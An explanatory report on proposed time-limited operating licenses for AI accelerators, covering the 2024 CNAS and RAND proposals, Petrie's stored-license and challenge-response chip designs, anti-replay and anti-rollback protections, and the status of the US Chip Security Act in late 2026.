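# Time-Limited Operating Licenses for AI Chips

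## What an operating license for an AI chip is

An operating license is a digitally signed message that allows one particular AI chip to run for a set time or do a set amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or runs very slowly until it receives a new license. Two American policy institutes published the idea in January 2024 as a way for a government to keep some control over powerful chips after their sale. The licenses would apply to accelerators, which are data center processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs, specialized for training and running AI models. So far the scheme is mostly a proposal.

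Suppose licenses last one calendar month, with a three-day grace period. In January a manufacturer sells an accelerator to a cloud company, which installs it in a data center. The company's software sends the chip's serial number to the license authority, which holds the signing key and decides which chips get licenses. The authority sends back a January license, and the chip checks the signature and starts working. The software repeats this exchange automatically on the first of every month.

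On September 12 thieves take the chip and set it up in a building that nobody can find. Two days later the company reports the loss, and the authority strikes the serial number off its list. The chip keeps running because its September license is still valid. The license's term (the time it covers) ends on September 30, and the three-day grace period ends on October 3. The chip then halts because it has no license or grace period left, a condition called a lapse. It has run for 19 days since the authority decided to refuse renewal, an interval this report calls the residual operating time. In December the thieves still have the chip, which is intact but computes nothing, and the authority has never sent it a command.

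### Withholding permission instead of sending a signal

An operating license is different from an export license, which is a government's legal permission to ship a chip abroad. An export license binds the exporter but does not change the hardware, so a chip runs just as well after it moves to a user or country outside the approval. This movement is called diversion. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

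A remote off signal would act on the hardware itself, but only if it reaches the chip. Whoever holds a smuggled chip can block the signal by unplugging the network cable or lining the room with metal. The sender also needs to know roughly where the chip is, or at least have a channel that still reaches it, and a careful smuggler prevents both.

An operating license makes a chip stop unless it receives a renewal message, whereas a chip with an off signal runs until it receives a message to stop. Isolating the chip is a smuggler's easiest way to defeat an off signal, but an isolated chip with a license stops when the license lapses, because only the authority can produce a fresh renewal message. The authority does not have to find the chip, reach it, or even know that it was stolen, provided that it renews only those chips whose owners can still account for them.

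An off signal that reaches a chip can stop it in seconds, whereas a refusal to renew a license takes effect only when the current license expires. The chip also cannot distinguish a refusal from an accident. If a fire destroys the authority's servers, or a war cuts an honest customer off from them, that customer's chips stop too. Engineers say that such a system "fails closed", meaning that it shuts down when it cannot confirm permission. A chip that failed open would keep running in the same circumstances, whether it belonged to an honest customer or had been stolen.

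Location tracking produces information about a chip but does not stop it from running. Someone must act on the result, and a chip with tracking alone can lose contact and keep computing. In the version described in Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, trusted servers at known places send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that owners could use such a check to show that their chips have not gone to a restricted buyer. An authority could also combine tracking with licensing by requiring a recent location check before renewing a chip's license.

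Advocates and critics discuss operating licenses mainly for three purposes. To counter smuggling, an authority would stop renewing the licenses of diverted chips, so black-market buyers could use them only for a short time. To guard against seizure, a company or government with a data center abroad could let the chips' licenses expire if the host state took over the building. In an emergency, authorities could withhold all renewals and halt much AI work.

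### How a chip recognizes a license

Licensing depends on the chip being able to verify that a license is genuine without contacting anyone. Digital signatures make this possible. The authority generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It computes a third number, the signature, from the private key and the text of a license, and attaches it to the license. The chip runs a calculation on the text, the signature and its stored copy of the public key. The calculation succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that text. The check fails if someone changes "30 days" to "300 days" or alters one digit of the serial number.

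No one can make signatures with the public key, so thieves who took a chip apart and read every number stored in it still could not forge a license. If the chip and the authority shared a password instead, thieves could read it from the chip and forge licenses.

In the simplest designs, the program that checks the license is part of the firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. The obvious attack is to install different firmware that skips the check. The common defense is secure boot, in which the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at startup and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. The design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) puts the authority's public key inside the firmware file, so that the manufacturer's signature protects the key as well as the program.

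A scheme built this way therefore depends on keeping two private keys secret, one held by the licensing authority and the other by the chip manufacturer. Someone who stole the authority's key could create valid licenses, but stealing the manufacturer's key would be worse because the thief could sign firmware that needs no license. Petrie partly addresses the first danger by requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two thirds. To address the second, the manufacturer has to guard its key and also watch for employees who might slip a back door into the official firmware.

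Besides the license, any scheme needs a meter and a restriction. The meter is a circuit or firmware routine that counts use, for example in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. The restriction takes effect when the count reaches the limit. It may halt the chip completely or put it in a degraded mode, in which it keeps working at reduced capacity. An attacker has to defeat only one of these three parts. Freezing the meter makes a single license last forever, and disconnecting the restriction lets the chip keep running normally after the license lapses. If the chip accepts the same license more than once, an attacker can keep renewing it with that license, even if the meter and the restriction work.

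### The proposals of January 2024

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Commerce Department tightened the rules and asked the public for technical mechanisms that might support them. Two papers on the subject appeared in January 2024.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the term "operating licenses" in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The paper argued that export controls must be very broad to work, which hurts American chip firms and annoys allies, and that smugglers were evading them anyway. It proposed a hardened "security module" on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would confirm that the firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a current license. If either check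 failed, it would block the chip from operating. The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew the license key, an arrangement CNAS called "not unlike the product licenses required to unlock proprietary software".

In that plan, the license was mainly a way to enforce other rules. An authority could withhold it from an owner who had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or who refused a legally required check on how the chip was being used. CNAS argued that this made secret monitoring and back doors unnecessary. It also pointed out that governments could have the mechanism built in and leave it unused until they needed it.

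In the other paper, a RAND working paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues called their version "offline licensing". A chip can check a signed license without a live connection, so someone can deliver the license by hand. According to Ansari, a GPU in the RAND scheme would drop to 1% of its computing performance when its license expired, while the CNAS module would stop the GPU. Petrie credits both papers with the idea and has since worked out two detailed designs, one in firmware and one in the chip's circuitry.

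Both papers built on existing technology. CNAS observed that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, and that similar mechanisms keep unauthorized apps off iPhones. But those features weren't strong enough to stop an owner who wants to break them, because commercial chip security mostly protects the owner from outsiders. A licensing scheme has to withstand an owner with physical access to the chip and money to spend on attacking it. CNAS estimated that developing adequate hardware security would take 18 months in the best case and four years at most. It suggested starting sooner with firmware on chips exported to places where diversion was likely. Next would come chips that show lasting evidence of tampering, for use where inspectors can visit, and eventually chips that resist tampering well enough to make most visits unnecessary.

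### Where things stand in late 2026

No accelerator on the market appears to ship with a mandatory operating license. The best evidence is Ansari's April 2026 survey, which grades 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI as currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. Ansari grades hardware-enforced licensing and built-in off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Remote disablement by withholding a license gets the same grade for engineering but "speculative" for political feasibility, because few states will want to depend on chips whose licenses a foreign government can let expire. Ansari grades location tracking by timed signals higher, as "near-term".

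Ansari based these grades on the literature and took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. The grades are hard to reconcile with Petrie's estimate that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six months. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100, then a leading accelerator, already had secure boot and protection against reinstalling old firmware.

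Much of the gap between Petrie's and Ansari's assessments comes from the attackers they have in mind. Petrie concedes that a firmware scheme is vulnerable to physical attack but expects such attacks to be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. Ansari's harsher grade, "requires R&D", fits a scheme that has to withstand a state, but it is probably too pessimistic about the engineering needed to stop an ordinary smuggler. Still, in Petrie's best case, licensing firmware would have reached chips within 12 months, and two years later Ansari was still describing proposals.

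Even if work started promptly, operating licenses would take years to have much effect. Ansari repeats the CNAS range of 18 months to four years for development and adds four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A firmware update to chips already in use would be quicker, if their owners installed it.

American legislation has so far addressed tracking but not licensing. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters he planned a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and to stop chips from booting without a proper license under the export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, addresses tracking. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it on May 15, 2025. According to Reuters'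 *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. Commerce would choose the mechanism, and periodic audits at the approved site would count. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group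 that supports the bill, describes the audit option as a protection for offline sites, which could not send out a location signal.

The clause does not make chips expire. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the draft bill avoids mandatory kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and postpones any throttling of chips until after further study. Under the bill, a smuggled accelerator that never responded to a location check would come under suspicion but keep running.

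The Chip Security Act has its best chance of passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Rehman expected the final text in December.

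The industry's position on whether tracking is feasible is unclear. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked. The other half of Foster's original plan, operating licenses, may return in 2027. According to Newsroom America, Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill that year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect.

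## How a chip checks its license

The two most detailed designs for a licensed AI chip come from James Petrie, a researcher who has worked with the Future of Life Institute. The 2024 design is firmware that could run on chips already in use, while the 2025 design is a set of circuits that only new chips could contain. The designs also differ in how they prevent reuse of an old license. In the 2024 design, called stored-license here, every license has a number and the chip records the numbers it has used. In the 2025 design, called challenge-response, the chip issues a new random number and accepts only a license signed for that number.

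### The stored-license design

A license in Petrie's 2024 design is a small file with three fields and a signature. The device ID identifies the one chip that may use the license. The license ID is a serial number that rises with each new license for that chip. The allowance is the amount of work the license covers, measured in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second.

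Secure boot comes first, so the chip is already running the manufacturer's official firmware when it turns to licenses. The firmware then works through a loop:

1. It searches the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a license that passes four checks. The device ID must match the chip's own ID. The license ID must be higher than any that the chip has used before. The allowance must be a reasonable number (a negative one would fail). The signature must fit both the text of the license and the authority's public key.
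2. If no license passes, the firmware reports an error, requests more licenses and blocks all computation until a valid one arrives.
3. If a license passes, the firmware records its ID as used and then adds its allowance to the meter.
4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware goes back to step 1.

Suppose a chip has used licenses up to number 12, and its owner loads numbers 13 and 14. The firmware accepts 13 and records its number. The chip runs for six days, halts, finds 14 and resumes, so the owner sees a short pause at most. The chip accepts only licenses numbered higher than any it has already used, so loading 13 a second time has no effect, and using 14 first by mistake makes 13 unusable. A license for the chip in the next slot fails the device check.

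The chip loses its meter reading when the power is cut. If it shuts down two days into license 13, the remaining four days' allowance is lost and the chip needs license 14 to start again. Petrie accepts this loss because saving the remainder would require memory that the firmware can rewrite but the owner cannot. Owners would want spare licenses in case of shutdowns, but each spare is running time that the authority has already granted. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, the authority could require a signed report from the chip showing that it has used up the earlier ones.

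### What the H100 already provides

Petrie wanted the firmware to work on existing chips, so the design relies on three common security features: secure boot, protection against reinstalling old firmware (rollback protection), and secure non-volatile memory, which stores the record of used licenses and the device ID.

The evidence that Nvidia's H100 has all three is limited. Nvidia's product brief for the chip lists only the first two. Petrie infers the secure memory, reasoning that the chip must store the oldest permitted firmware version somewhere its owner can't alter.

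Other documents support the part about firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a dedicated security processor in GPUs of the H100's generation and the next, Blackwell. It starts from read-only memory and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the main control program. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the hardware blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

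The product brief credits these protections to a separate security chip called the CEC, but an owner probably couldn't disable them by removing it. Nvidia told customers in *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, a notice about the previous generation of cards, that cards without the CEC still had secure boot and rollback protection because the GPU itself contains the primary security hardware.

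Memory for recording used licenses is a bigger worry. Petrie proposes to use the chip's spare fuses, links that the chip can burn once and never restore, and guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be free. If each license burns one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits can use 100 licenses, or one every 18 days for five years. But a restart also uses up a license, because the leftover allowance is lost. The 100 bits would therefore also limit how many times the chip could start, which could be a serious problem in a data center that restarts its machines for updates and repairs.

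Petrie's fallback is a challenge-response scheme in firmware that avoids this problem. At startup, the chip could generate a request containing random data, which the owner would forward to the authority. The authority's signed reply would unlock a set number of operations. Because the reply is valid only for that request, the chip would not need a record of old licenses. Petrie's only stated objection is that the scheme makes the system more complex.

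In 2024, Petrie estimated that licensing firmware would take from three months for a proof of concept to 12 months for deployment. Petrie thought the job was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, since licensing firmware does not have to tell one kind of work from another. Petrie called the estimates rough because outsiders couldn't see how the chip works in detail, and they still can't. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to work out how the H100's security system operates by intercepting messages between its parts, and they describe the functions of its security processors as "largely undocumented".

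The estimates cover only the engineering, so the 12 months would start when Nvidia agreed to cooperate or a law compelled it to. Because the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, a government could not install its own licensing program without the company. Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches, arguing that they "create single points of failure".

### The challenge-response design

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the license check from firmware into the chip's circuits and building thousands of copies of it into each chip. Designers would scatter small circuits called security blocks among the circuits that do the computing. Each block would have its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance, and would control a small piece of logic that the chip needs to work properly.

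When the power comes on, every block's allowance is zero, so the logic it controls does nothing. Each block then goes through the following steps:

1. The block generates a 128-bit nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. A small processor on the chip could collect the nonces from all the blocks and send them out, and the chip's owner passes them to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a license for each nonce and sends the licenses back. The chip delivers each one to the block that issued the nonce.
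4. The block checks the signature against its nonce and the authority's public key. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic until a new license arrives.

The route between a block and the authority doesn't need to be secure. The processor that collects the nonces, the owner's software and the network can all lose or delay a license, but none of them can produce a valid one without the authority's private key.

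Nonces are 128 bits long, so repeats practically never happen. Petrie assumes 36 trillion earlier licenses, about what a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years at two licenses per block per day. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is then about 1 in 10^25.

The public key is part of the circuit's physical layout, so no attacker or careless technician can replace it after manufacture, but neither can the authority. If someone stole the matching private key, the manufacturer could update chips that use the firmware design with a new public key, but a chip with a hard-wired key would accept forged licenses for as long as it worked. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and, as in the 2024 design, requiring several signatures.

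The blocks would take up little space. Most of a block is its signature checker, and engineers have built a compact one from fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is fewer than 36,000 transistors. The random number generator needs about 70 more, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

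That figure leaves out the design work. Engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks between circuits whose timing is already tight, and Petrie admits this could complicate the layout. They would also have to test the block thoroughly, because a flaw in it could stop lawful owners' chips from working.

### Why an attacker must defeat most of the blocks

The logic that a block controls can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 or right for a 1. Without a license, the switch stops passing packets, and the computation that depended on them goes wrong. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing by unlocking one block and has to unlock the others too, without damaging the switch or adder that each one controls.

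Petrie argues that the blocks reverse the situation security engineers usually complain about, where a defender has to win every time and an attacker only once. A technique that unlocks a block 999 times in 1,000 and ruins its logic the other time would almost always work against a chip with a single check. On a chip with 10,000 blocks, it would ruin about ten of them on average, and the chance of ruining none is about 1 in 22,000.

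One such technique is to rewire the circuit with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. The most common versions are too coarse for the features of modern AI chips. Petrie also proposes putting each block's security transistors beside the logic they protect, so that a misaimed beam would break both.

The calculation works only for attacks that must be repeated on each block, with each attempt failing independently. A stolen signing key would unlock every block at once, and so might a mistake in the block's design. Attackers can also glitch a chip by disturbing its power supply or firing a laser at it so that a circuit skips a step. A voltage glitch might affect many blocks together. To defend against glitches, Petrie has the blocks run their checks at random moments and adds detectors that reset the allowance when they sense a glitch.

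To guard against design mistakes, Petrie would put several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would use other signature methods, including ones that should withstand quantum computers. Others would replace the random number generator with a counter. A few would compare the license with secret bits the manufacturer had stored in the block, without using cryptography.

The introduction to Petrie's paper says an attacker has to defeat every block, but a later passage says a majority. The difference matters if software can route work around the disabled parts of a chip. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path through the chip, but nobody can say how much of a chip an attacker could recover by unlocking half the blocks until someone lays out a real one this way.

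The design is also meant only to prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more. The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret, non-governmental project with perhaps $1 billion to spend. A state that openly attacks chips in its possession is a harder case, which Petrie calls "ambitious."

### Comparing the designs

| | Stored-license design (2024) | Challenge-response design (2025) |
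|---|---|---|
| Speed of deployment | Firmware update, within 12 months at best; works on suitable chips already sold | New chips only, after years of design and manufacturing |
| Secure memory | Needed to record used licenses | Not needed in the main version |
| Communication | Licenses go in; the owner reads out the device ID once | Nonces go out and licenses come in at every renewal and restart |
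| Physical attack | One successful attack can free the whole chip | The attacker must defeat most of thousands of blocks |

The best argument for firmware is that it can be deployed sooner than new hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* favors methods that work on existing chips, because manufacturers keep making chips without any such mechanism while researchers work on new hardware. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a hardware version was two to four years away.

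Physical security is the best argument for the blocks. Nvidia has built some protection against glitching into its GPUs. But its confidential computing features, which keep a customer's data secret even from the data center's operator, are not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list such attacks as out of scope. A smuggler who has the chip could try them.

With stored licenses, the authority could give an isolated data center a year's supply on a memory stick, but it could not revoke any of them afterward. With challenge-response, the authority can't sign a license until the chip has produced the nonce, and the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so an owner can't build up a reserve that survives a restart. However, a chip that restarts during a network outage stays off until someone carries its nonces to the authority and brings back the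 licenses. Some operators of air-gapped facilities, which have no network connection to the outside, may also object to sending any data out.

Petrie originally planned to start with firmware and later move to hardware that accepted the same licenses. That plan doesn't work with the 2025 blocks, because their licenses are issued in response to a nonce and have no serial number. Petrie's firmware fallback would fit better, since it already uses random requests and signed replies. It also doesn't burn a fuse for every license. Where chips can send messages out, the fallback looks like a better first version than Petrie's main proposal, the stored-license design.

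Another option is to protect one strong check instead of spreading thousands of small ones across the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with Onni Aarne and two others, proposes a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors everything going into and out of the AI chip. It could require a license for all use of the chip or only for certain actions. Ansari finds a weakness in each approach. The scattered blocks have no protective enclosure, while the separate processor is easier to shield but is a single point of failure. Nobody has yet worked out how much passing all its data through this processor would slow the chip.

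### What engineers have built so far

No one appears to have published a working version of either of Petrie's designs as of early December 2026. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) gives a different impression. It proposes that the people affected by an AI agent should decide together how much computing it gets, with a signed, expiring license to enforce the decision, and it lists licensing among the mechanisms that "now prototype" this kind of enforcement. But the licensing work it cites consists of the CNAS proposal and a Petrie design, and its own contribution is mathematical.

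In April 2026, two Princeton undergraduates wrote theses on a related device, the hardware kill switch. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, designed a circuit that disables or slows a GPU on receiving an authenticated 64-byte message, and verified it in circuit code for two GPU designs. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a millionth of a second at two billion cycles per second, and the circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. This is good evidence that authentication in hardware can be quick and small. But the circuit waits for an off signal, so it would not stop a chip whose owner blocks the signal. It also stores a secret key, which Petrie's main design avoids.

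*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026) describes a circuit that restricts a GPU while it is running. The circuit cuts off some of the fast memory that the GPU's cores share, so they can't exchange data as quickly. A licensing scheme could use such a circuit to slow a chip after its license lapses, but someone would have to connect it to a license check.

In November, *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) described the closest thing to a working license check, a device that sits between an ordinary processor and a small accelerator. The device runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A separate board approves each job by encrypting it together with a sequence number. The device checks the whole job, accepts it only if the number is higher than any before, records the number and starts the accelerator. In tests with a language model, it released all 21,000 approved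 jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

Petrie's stored-license design also uses a rising number and a record made before work begins, and El-Hadedy's gate has both working in hardware. However, each of El-Hadedy's approvals covers a single job and does not expire after a set time. The gate is meant to resist faulty or hostile software, and El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope. A reset erases the gate's key and its memory of past jobs, so its security depends on someone trusted controlling the reset, but a smuggler with physical possession of the accelerator would control it.

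## Stopping reuse, copying and old firmware

The owner of a licensed chip may be the person who wants to cheat, so the license protocol (the rules by which the chip and the authority exchange messages) has to work without a trusted operator. It needs four properties:

- Freshness means that an old license does not work again. If it did, one license would run a chip forever.
- Uniqueness means that a license unlocks only one chip. Otherwise the owner of one approved chip could share its license with thousands of smuggled ones.
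- Currency means that the chip cannot return to firmware that lacks the license check or has a broken one. An owner who could reinstall such firmware would need no license.
- Authenticity means that only the authority can produce a license. If owners could write their own, the authority would have nothing to withhold.

### Freshness

The stored-license design needs a record of the highest license number a chip has used, and ordinary rewritable memory can't protect that record. Suppose the record is in flash memory, the kind in a USB stick, and is set to 12. The owner copies the memory, runs license 13 and then restores the copy. The record is 12 again, so the chip accepts license 13 a second time. Petrie points out that signing the record would not prevent this, because the restored copy also has a valid signature.

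The chip should keep the record in a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only go up and that survives a loss of power. One-time fuses can serve as the counter, but they can't count in ordinary binary, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would require restoring two burned fuses. Instead, the chip burns one fuse per license, so 13 burned fuses mean 13 used licenses.

Counting this way uses up fuses quickly. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes a similar counter for firmware versions in Caliptra, an open-source security core for data center chips. It recommends three fuses per step and counts the step if any of the three reads as burned, because a faulty fuse is far more likely to read as unburned than to burn by itself. A chip with 100 spare fuses would then have enough for 33 licenses instead of 100, which is one every 55 days for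 five years.

New chips could have more room to record firmware versions and used licenses. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a 255-step fuse counter for firmware versions. Petrie estimates that a security block in the 2025 hardware design would need 2,000 antifuses (fuses that close a circuit instead of breaking it) to record five years of daily licenses.

The chip records a license before it starts work because an owner could otherwise cut the power before the chip made the record. Burning the fuse can also fail, for example because the voltage is wrong. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, which covers firmware counters in the company's car computers, describes a chip that continues starting up after a failed burn and tries again at the next startup. That is reasonable for a version counter, but for a license counter the chip should read the fuse back and add the allowance only if the burn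 worked.

Rewritable memory can hold the record if only the chip can write to it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests putting flash memory in a secure enclosure, with a capacitor to power a final save of the count if the power fails. The memory's security would depend on the enclosure, but it could count many more steps than fuses allow and could also preserve the unused part of a license.

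A nonce makes the record unnecessary. The chip issues a new random number, the nonce, with each request, accepts only a license signed for that nonce, and then discards the nonce. An old license contains an old nonce, so it fails. The chip has to store only the current nonce, and if a power cut erases it, the chip generates another. However, an old license could work again if the random number generator repeated a number. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness to make this less likely. Some blocks could instead build the nonce from their ID and a counter, which prevents repeats but requires permanent memory again.

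Apple already uses nonces to control software installation. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, each request to its authorization server includes a nonce, the chip's unique ID and cryptographic measurements of the software. The server checks that Apple still permits those versions, adds the chip's ID and signs the result. This prevents an authorization from being reused later, copied to another chip or issued for firmware Apple no longer permits. However, it authorizes only the installation, so the device needs no renewal to keep running.

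### Uniqueness

The device ID in a stored license doesn't have to be secret. Owners must be able to read it from the chip to request licenses, but nobody should be able to change it. If an owner could write the same ID into 1,000 chips, one license would work on all of them. If a chip has no permanent ID, Petrie suggests having it generate a random one and store that in secure memory.

A nonce also ties a license to one chip, since no other chip is waiting for that number. But the authority can't tell from a random number which chip produced it, and chips can't sign their requests because Petrie's main hardware design stores no secrets on them. An owner with one approved chip and one smuggled chip could submit the smuggled chip's nonce under the approved chip's name. If the authority limited each name to one chip's worth of licenses, the owner would gain no extra computing, but the authority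 still wouldn't know which chip was running.

A private key unique to each chip would close this gap. The chip would sign its nonce, and the authority would check the signature against a register of public keys. The H100 already has such a key. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia burns it into the chip's fuses, keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. This suggests copies exist outside the chip for a while. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes having the chip generate its own key as safer, because nobody then has to trust the factory to delete copies.

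Caliptra allows this. Its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lets the chip's own random number generator supply the secret behind the chip's identity key, and forbids exposing that key outside the chip at any stage. Nvidia helped start the project, along with AMD, Google and Microsoft, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). The factory still has to certify that each new public key belongs to a genuine chip. In Caliptra's first version, an impostor in the supply chain could have submitted their own key at this step. Version 2.0 added protection for certification requests.

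If someone copies a chip's private key, other chips can use its identity. The authority can limit the gain by signing no more licenses per identity each month than one chip can use, so the clones have to share one chip's allowance. Without this limit, every clone could get a full allowance.

A copied key also undermines location checks, because a chip at an approved site could use it to answer for a chip elsewhere. An authority that required a location check before each renewal could then unknowingly renew a smuggled chip's license. If the authority discovered the cloning, it could revoke the shared identity, but the genuine chip would lose its licenses along with the clones.

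### Currency

An old firmware release keeps its valid signature after the manufacturer finds a flaw in it, so secure boot still accepts it. With rollback protection, the chip stores the lowest version it may run, usually in fuses, and blocks anything older. Releases that predate a licensing scheme are a problem because they have no license check. Petrie would have the factory raise the minimum version on new chips before sale and ask owners of existing chips to raise it when they first install the licensing firmware.

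The weakness in this protection is that a chip can still go back to any older version at or above its minimum. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a device running version 10 with a minimum of 7 can go back to versions 7, 8 and 9. Suppose version 8 has a flaw that lets a chip run without a license. Even after the manufacturer fixes the flaw in version 9, an owner can reinstall version 8 on any chip with a minimum of 8 or lower, for as long as the chip lasts. Because one flawed release is enough to let owners bypass licensing in this way, Petrie recommends thorough testing before each release and outside review of the licensing design.

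Honest operators have reasons to keep the minimum low. If a new release breaks something, they will want to go back to the old one. Raising the minimum is also irreversible, so if a release raises it too far by mistake, the manufacturer has to issue another release that meets the new minimum. A counter with 32 steps allows only 32 increases. After that, the chip still enforces the last minimum but can't exclude any later release that turns out to be flawed. CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra's main firmware counter 128 bits.

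A licensing scheme must require owners to accept increases in the minimum firmware version, which are optional on Nvidia's car computers after sale. The authority could require proof of the new minimum before it renewed a license. Petrie suggested using the signed reports that chips can already produce about themselves, and hoped that manufacturers could add the stored minimum to them. Caliptra's certificates already include it, along with the version of the firmware being started. Code in read-only memory issues the certificate before that firmware runs, so a flaw in the firmware can't change it. An old certificate would still prove that the minimum is at least the value it records, because the minimum can't be lowered.

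CNAS wanted its security module to force users to install firmware fixes. An isolated chip can't detect that a fix exists, but the authority could write the new minimum firmware version into the next license and have the chip raise its own minimum before granting more running time. This would work only on chips that still need licenses, so an owner who was already exploiting the flaw in version 8 could ignore the new license.

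### Authenticity

Someone who steals the authority's private key can defeat the other checks by signing licenses with the correct device ID and the next number or the current nonce. The authority might not notice, because the chip doesn't have to contact it.

Multi-party signing makes such a theft harder. If every license needs signatures from six of nine regulators, the thief has to steal six keys. Using a different key for each batch of chips limits the damage. If the authority divides a million chips into 20 equal batches, one stolen key unlocks only 50,000 of them. This helps less if the authority keeps all 20 keys in the same place, because a thief could steal them together.

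If a license-signing key is stolen, the chips have to stop accepting licenses signed with it. When licensing is done in firmware, this takes a new release with a new public key and an increase in the chips' minimum firmware version. Otherwise, their owners could reinstall the old release, which accepts the stolen key. Alternatively, a chip could have several public keys built in, with fuses for retiring them. Caliptra has such fuses for the keys that verify firmware, and a chip could have similar ones for license keys.

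Rollback protection doesn't help if the manufacturer's firmware key leaks, because a thief can give unlicensed firmware any version number. Caliptra requires two signatures on its firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the chip's owner. In a licensing scheme, the authority could be the second signer, so that neither a thief with the manufacturer's key nor a dishonest employee could release firmware alone. But the manufacturer would then need the authority to sign every urgent fix.

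### One license copied to 1,000 chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, but the authority has approved only chip A. The authority issues license 13 for chip A, with an allowance of just under six days. The company copies the license file to all 1,000 chips.

Copying the file doesn't change its text, so the signature is valid on every copy. The other 999 chips reject the file because it contains chip A's ID instead of their own. If the company edits each copy to show the right ID, the 999 chips reject it because the text no longer matches the signature. Chip A accepts the license, records the number 13 and runs for six days. If the company then loads the file again, chip A rejects it because the license's number is no longer higher than the last one used.

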